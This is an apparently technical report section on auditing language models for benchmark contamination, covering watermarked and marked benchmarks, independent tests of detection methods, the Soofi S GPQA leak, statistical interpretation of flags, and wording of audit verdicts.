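In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) propose that a benchmark's author produce several watermarked rewordings of each question, each with a different key, then publish one and keep the rest private. If a model predicts the published versions better than the private ones, it has probably trained on the published ones. In their main experiment, they continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four benchmarks once each. The test detected all four, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007.

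STAMP needs token probabilities, so a text-only auditor can't run it as published. But its private versions of a benchmark could improve the quizzes in which a model picks the original from several paraphrases. A machine would have written every option, including the published one, so the model couldn't find the answer by recognizing human writing. Rastogi and colleagues found that a simple word-counting classifier could tell human originals from machine rewordings with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks, but did no better than chance at telling apart rewordings made with different keys.

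An author could therefore write four versions of each question, publish one chosen at random, and later ask a model which of the four it recognises. The random choice would have to be made separately for each question, and the quiz would have to vary the order of the versions. A clean model would then pick the published version 25% of the time, and the chance of it doing so on at least 65 of 200 questions would be about 1%. None of the studies cited here has tried this quiz, so nobody knows how often it would detect a leak. It also works best the first time, because running it sends the private versions to the provider.

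### Filtering, paraphrase and quality

None of these methods helps with a benchmark that is already public. An author can release a marked edition of an old benchmark, but the test will not detect a model that trained on the unmarked copies. The methods differ in how easily a developer can remove the marker, on purpose or through ordinary data cleaning.

| Marker | If someone rewords the questions | How a developer could remove it |
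|---|---|---|
| Canary string | It survives only if the string is copied too | Search for the string |
| DyePack | It fails if the trigger phrases change | Drop questions whose published answer looks wrong |
| One of several right answers | It survives, because the random choice is in the answer | Train on all the right answers |
| Watermarked wording | It weakens or disappears | Reword the questions |

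Anyone who already has a strong model can easily spot DyePack's wrong answers. Suppose a benchmark has 900 ordinary questions and 100 marked ones, with ten options each. If a model solves 95% of the questions, its answers would differ from the benchmark's on about 45 ordinary questions and about 90 marked ones. A developer could drop those 135 questions and keep the other 865. But a developer with such a model would gain little from the leaked answers. Cheng and colleagues accept that their markers can be removed, but argue that the extra work would discourage cheating.

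Watermarks have a similar gap. Sander and colleagues designed theirs mainly to detect accidental leaks, and they note that a developer could avoid detection by training only on the answers, with the questions supplied as input. The experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test showed that this form of training also raises scores.

Rewording can also damage the questions. Three Llama models scored about the same on the original and watermarked versions of ARC-Easy and kept their ranking. On MMLU, however, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 38% to 42%, and it also rose when the questions were reworded without a watermark. Some mathematics questions stopped making sense when an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote them, and a 70-billion-parameter model fixed only some of these. Mathematics and code also allow little variation in wording, which leaves little room for a watermark. Someone should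 read every rewritten question before publication.

With DyePack, the benchmark's author has to leave out the marked questions when scoring a model. If 10% of the questions are marked and outside users score the whole file, a clean model that solves 80% of the ordinary questions and matches 10% of the marked ones will get 73%. Telling users which questions to skip would also tell developers which ones are marked.

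### Trusting the author's key

The exact false-positive rates hold only if the author made her random choices as she says she did. If she picked the answers by hand, she may have favored the larger number or option C, and an uncontaminated model with the same bias would match her answers too often. A language model asked to choose "at random" would also be biased, so the author should use a proper random number generator.

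A dishonest author could also wait until she had seen a model's replies, then choose a watermark key or triggers that make the model look contaminated. If she tried 1,000 watermark keys on a clean model, she could expect about one to give a p-value of 0.001 or lower by chance. With DyePack, she could search the published questions for phrases where the model's answers happened to match the answer key, then claim those phrases were the triggers.

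She can rule out such searches by committing to her choices in advance. On the day of publication, she posts a cryptographic hash of a file that contains the key, the list of marked questions, the test, the threshold and a long random string. The hash is a short code, and any later change to the file would produce a different one. The random string keeps the hash from revealing anything useful about the file. When she accuses a developer, she releases the file, and anyone can check the hash and repeat the calculation.

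Releasing the file also lets every developer see which markers to remove. An author who expects to audit later models should therefore divide the markers into several groups, post a separate hash for each group, and reveal only one group per accusation.

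## How often the tests are wrong and how to word a verdict

Someone who plants a marker knows its false-positive rate before testing any model. For most other tests, an auditor has only the error rates published by their developers. Such tests did much worse when other researchers tried them on models with known training data.

### Independent comparisons

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three tests on 25 open models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. All three tests need token probabilities:

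- LLM Dataset Inference adds up weak signs of memorisation across a whole dataset and compares the total with that of a reference set the model has not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is similar, but a language model writes the reference set.
- CoDeC checks whether other items from the same dataset make an item easier to predict.

The table adds up the results for each test, counting an uncertain CoDeC score as wrong.

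| Test | Correct | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | False alarms when the reference set differs from the dataset, and missed leaks in small datasets |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | A benchmark has too little text for building a realistic reference set |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Similar scores for the seen and unseen parts of a dataset |

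Even a score of 73% may overstate how well a test works if most of the datasets are clean. One experiment used three sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers had trained them on GSM8K's training questions but not on its test questions or any part of MMLU or DROP, a reading benchmark. Always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, while LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 and CoDeC in 9.

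LLM Dataset Inference wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP on all three models. It used each benchmark's test questions as the reference set, and Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that these differ from the training questions in style or difficulty. A text-only auditor would run the same risk by using one part of a benchmark as the control for the other. The problem with CoDeC also applies to text-only audits, because a model trained on half of a benchmark may seem familiar with the rest.

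Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models whose training data is secret. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K, and they infer that Google probably did not train it on GSM8K's training questions. The lack of a flag is weak evidence, because the same test missed a known leak of medical exam questions in all seven medical models they tried.

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers and identified eight assumptions behind the tests, such as that a model's answers vary less on questions it has seen. They conclude that six can fail. The other two are that a model can fill in missing details of an item it has seen and that its score drops when the questions change. The only reason these two are not among the six is that they are hard to check, and several text-only tests depend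 on them.

In their own experiments, Fu and colleagues took seen and unseen texts from the same source. On pre-training data, every measure had an AUC close to 0.5. On fine-tuning data, the results varied widely. For one medical dataset, perplexity separated seen from unseen texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. But the share of true tokens that ranked among the model's five most likely, which is closer to what a text-only auditor can observe, had an AUC of only 0.41. A leak can therefore be easy to detect from the model's probabilities but hard to detect from its choice of words.

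### Text-only tests on a known leak

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) is the most relevant comparison for a text-only audit. Three of its five tests need only prompts and replies: the completion test, the quiz with paraphrases, and a new quiz in which the model picks the item that comes next in the benchmark file. Samuel, Zhou and Zou fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on known shares of several benchmarks, keeping the questions but replacing the answers with worked solutions. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. Guessing would give 25% on either quiz.

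| Benchmark | Share in the fine-tuning data | Paraphrase quiz | Order quiz | Exact or near completions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 100% | 29% → 33% | 26% → 24% | 0 → 0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 33% → 38% | 23% → 21% | 0 → 0 |
| DROP, training questions | 50% | 29% → 29% | 23% → 31% | 0 → 0 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 75% → 76% | 28% → 14% | 4 → 0 |
| GSM8K, training questions | 25% | 60% → 37% | 27% → 22% | 1 → 0 |
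| ARC-Challenge, test questions | 0% | 25% → 31% | 21% → 36% | 0 → 0 |

With 100 items per quiz, a change of up to about 13 points could easily be chance. Only three quiz results changed by more than that, all in the wrong direction. Two fell after a leak, and one rose on questions that had not leaked.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 allows a similar check on a commercial model. OpenAI found roughly 21–25% of DROP and HumanEval in the training data. Samuel and colleagues ran their completion test on both benchmarks and found no match. On the paraphrase quiz, GPT-4 scored lower on DROP's test questions than on any other dataset they tried.

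### Why tests miss contamination

Later training can make contamination harder to detect without removing its effect on scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, exposed models to half the questions of six benchmarks and tried ten tests for telling the halves apart. One test based on token probabilities had an average AUC of 0.75 at first, but 0.61 after a further stage of reinforcement learning on other questions. The contaminated model still scored 45.6% on the benchmarks, against 40.5% for a model that had the same training without the leaked questions.

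In another experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated four finished reasoning models. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but the completion test and CDD, the two tests that a text-only auditor could run, had average AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.57. One reason is that the models also became more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so the seen and unseen halves differed little. The benchmarks are small and the AUCs noisy, but the pattern fits the steep drop in exact completions from the base to the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B. None of the ten tests compares scores on original and altered questions, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would have worked better.

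In 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. Reworded GPQA test questions had leaked into its training data, in both English and machine-translated German. The data included practice questions reworded from what were supposed to be the training sets of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training set, but the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face files all GPQA test questions under the default label "train", and the consortium's software relied on that label.

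This account comes from version 3.0 of the consortium's own pre-training report, as summarised in The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). People outside the project found the questions after the release because the training data was public. Nobody had noticed anything during training. The model's GPQA score climbed from 32.3 to 43.4, but scores on other tests rose in much the same way.

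The leak affected one of the results announced at launch, a lead of 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture. The leak's share of that lead is unknown. The consortium dropped GPQA from its evaluation, which left the ranking of the 16 compared models unchanged. A check with private questions confirmed the other results. An outside auditor running a completion test would probably have missed the leak, because the practice questions did not use GPQA's wording.

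In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) compared different kinds of leak by adding four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension items to the training data of a small Pythia model. Exact copies left the strongest trace, paraphrases a weaker one, and copies with the words shuffled the weakest. The apparent trace from training on the answers alone was due to drift in the baseline.

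### How large a leak a test could have found

A clean result means little unless the auditor knows how large a leak her test could have detected. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for this. It starts with the test's efficacy, e, which is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. The smallest leaked share of a benchmark that the test would catch 80% of the time, at a 5% false-positive rate, is roughly:

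α = 2.486 / (e · √m)

Here m is the number of benchmark items. If the auditor has only n controls, she replaces m with 1 / (1/m + 1/n).

Lau and colleagues measured flag rates of 17% for seen items and 5% for unseen ones when testing single documents on open models. For a test with these rates, the difference is 0.12 and the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218, so e is 0.12 / 0.218 = 0.55. The table shows the result for a benchmark of 500 items.

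| Controls | Smallest leak that the test would usually detect |
|---|---|
| 60 | 62% of the items |
| 300 | 33% |
| Practically unlimited | 20% |

With 60 controls, the test would often find no contamination even if half the benchmark had leaked. Writing more controls helps far more here than testing more benchmark items.

The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose the number of items for nine audits of open models, and it failed in all nine. They got reliable plans by simulating the actual test on items they knew the model had or had not seen. Most auditors of a commercial model lack enough items that they know it has seen, so they will have to assume a detection rate and state it.

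### Exposure does not determine inflation

How much a leak raises a score depends partly on how many copies of the test are in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of clean models, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum.

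Yet a single copy made the test set much easier for the models to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that training on clean data could not achieve this with any amount of computing power. They reached that estimate by extrapolating a fitted curve to infinite computing power, and it applies to predicting the text of the solutions, not to solving the problems. Still, the experiment shows that exposure can be detectable in a model's probabilities without affecting its score.

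When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to the clean level, no matter how many copies of the problems the models had seen. These models were too small to solve such problems, so their gains came entirely from memorization. A large model could learn something general from the same leaked problems.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. An auditor who can only sample at temperature 1 may therefore find less inflation than appears on a leaderboard that uses greedy decoding.

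The effect also depends on how much more text the model is trained on after the leak. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) found that the advantage on multiple-choice benchmarks fades as training continues on new text. *Train Once, Answer All* confirms this, but the advantage remained statistically significant for questions that appeared 144 times. It was also significant for questions with the fewest copies but not for those in between, probably because the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

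Score inflation from contamination can fade during training and return after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the start. By the end of this training, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After both groups went through post-training on clean data, the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher in nearly every comparison.

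Differences of that size are within the margin of error for a single model on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test questions, so the evidence is the consistent pattern across models. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example solutions, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on benchmarks that had not leaked, so part of their gain was real ability.

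Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning had the opposite effect on their most heavily contaminated models, which got worse at predicting the test solutions. Because the results differ so much, an auditor has to measure the inflation on the version of the model that people use, rather than calculate it from the number of leaked copies.

### From a test result to a probability

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a benchmark was in a model's training data. Her test flags 60% of contaminated benchmarks and 2% of clean ones. In 1,000 such cases, 300 benchmarks would be contaminated, and the test would flag 180 of them. It would also flag 14 of the 700 clean ones.

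- After a flag, the probability of contamination is 180 / (180 + 14) = 93%.
- After a clean result, it is 120 / (120 + 686) = 15%.

If the false-positive rate is 10%, the test flags 70 clean benchmarks, and a flag raises the probability to only 180 / 250 = 72%. The starting probability, or prior, matters just as much:

| Prior | After a flag, 2% false positives | After a flag, 10% false positives | After a clean result, 2% false positives |
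|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 24% | 2% |
| 10% | 77% | 40% | 4% |
| 30% | 93% | 72% | 15% |
| 60% | 98% | 90% | 38% |

The auditor should use a high prior probability of contamination for a benchmark that has been on the web with its answers for years, and a low prior for one published a month before the training cutoff. Old estimates may be out of date, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month in late 2026. People will disagree about the prior, so the auditor should give the result for several.

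The two error rates are usually less certain than this example suggests. Even after testing 59 control datasets without a false alarm, we can only conclude that the false-positive rate is probably below 5%. At 5%, a flag raises the probability of contamination to 84% instead of 93%. The 60% detection rate may have been measured on open models and be far too high for a commercial one. If the true detection rate is 10%, a clean result lowers the probability of contamination only from 30% to 28%.

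### Why two flags count for less than they seem to

The same calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. A flag multiplies the odds by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 60 / 2 = 30. The new odds are 12.9, which is a probability of 93%, as before.

Suppose a completion test and a paraphrase quiz both have these error rates and both flag the benchmark. If the tests make their mistakes independently, each flag multiplies the odds of contamination by 30, and the probability is 99.7%. But suppose the quiz also flags half of the clean benchmarks that the completion test wrongly flags, and 80% of the contaminated ones that it correctly flags. The quiz then multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and the probability is 95%.

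Such overlap is likely, because formulaic questions can make both the endings easy to guess and the original wording easy to recognise. Tests that use the same poor set of controls will also share the errors it causes. Clean results overlap as well, because later training can hide a leak from several tests at once. Combining two clean results as if they were independent would lower the estimated probability of contamination to 7%, when the true figure may be close to the 15% from one test.

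Samuel and colleagues found little agreement among their five tests. The highest correlation between any two was 0.32, and between the completion test and the paraphrase quiz it was −0.07. These low correlations don't show that the tests' errors are independent, because the calculation mixed contaminated and clean datasets, and because tests that mostly measure noise will not correlate with anything. The auditor needs to know how often two tests raise a false alarm on the same clean benchmark.

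She can avoid multiplying by fixing one rule for the whole set of tests, such as "at least two of three flags", and running all the tests on control datasets to see how often the rule gives a false alarm.

### Wording the verdict

The wording should match the evidence and say what the test could not have detected. This scale covers exposure only:

| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| The model reproduces a secret random marker, or the developer finds the items in its data | "The training data included text from this benchmark." |
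| Several long, hard-to-guess passages word for word, and none from matched controls | "The training data very probably included this benchmark or close copies of it." |
| Significantly more flags than on the controls, but the passages are short or the match is imperfect | "There is some evidence that the training data included this benchmark. Familiarity with similar material could also explain the result." |
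| The tests disagree, or the missing replies could reverse the result | "The audit was inconclusive." |
| No more flags than on the controls, in a test that worked on known material | "We found no sign of contamination. The test would probably have missed a leak of less than [share] of the items, or a reworded one." |
| No flags, even on material the model has almost certainly seen | "The test does not work on this model." |

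*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, likewise recommends presenting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the auditor's access, not as evidence of clean training data. It also advises auditors to record which items or variants they looked for, how they calibrated the test, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the training cutoff.

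The verdict should report inflation in its own sentence, with a number and an interval, for example "Rewriting the questions lowered the score by 9 points more on the benchmark than on new questions (95% interval 2 to 16)." If the auditor didn't measure inflation, she should say so.

Suppose a model completes 30 of the 500 questions in Arithmetic set B and none of 60 controls. "Model X cheated on Arithmetic set B" would be a poor verdict. A better one is:

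> Model X completed 30 of 500 questions word for word and none of 60 new questions in the same style (p = 0.03). This is some evidence that its training data included the benchmark or close copies. We do not know how many questions leaked, and we did not test whether the score is inflated.

The word "cheated" is wrong in a verdict even when exposure is certain, because none of these tests can reveal intent. The Soofi S leak, for example, came from a misleading label on a website.

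### What more access would add

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI listed the share of each exam and benchmark that it had found in the model's training data, and scored those questions separately from the rest. For most academic benchmarks, it estimated the share from 1,000 random examples. Such figures are direct evidence of exposure and give some idea of how much it inflates scores, although the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

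*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* argues for publishing overlap figures, but they have been rare. In October 2024, Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models and found that no developer had disclosed the training data. Developers can also use methods that don't involve the training data, such as Anthropic's screen for memorised code patches. That screen can catch copying from any source, but not exposure that leaves no visible copy.

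Outside auditors could get more access in several ways, each with its own costs:

| Access | What it would add | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer searches its data for the auditor's questions | Direct evidence of exposure, including near copies if the search covers them | The developer sees any unpublished questions, and the auditor has to trust the search |
| Token probabilities for any text | The perplexity, order and CoDeC tests | The developer reveals more about how its model works |
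| The base model and earlier checkpoints | Traces that later training has hidden, and changes in the score over time | Security, and the work of running unreleased models |
| The training data itself | Independent searches, including for paraphrases and translations | Copyright, privacy, trade secrets, and the work of searching trillions of tokens |

Token probabilities alone would not be enough. Zarzecki and colleagues had them and still got 40% of their cases wrong. They conclude that openness about training data remains the most reliable basis for trusting a benchmark score. Such openness is possible for a large model even when some of its data is under a commercial licence. The Decoder reports that licensed newspaper articles make up about 1.3% of the training mix for one such model, Soofi S, and that outsiders can reconstruct about 99% of the whole mix.

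For companies that will not go that far, the easiest improvement is to search their training data themselves. The auditor can test the search by mixing in some passages that are almost certainly in the data, such as old Wikipedia text; reworded versions of other such passages; and some passages she has just written. If the search misses the reworded passages, it would also miss a leak like the one in Soofi S.
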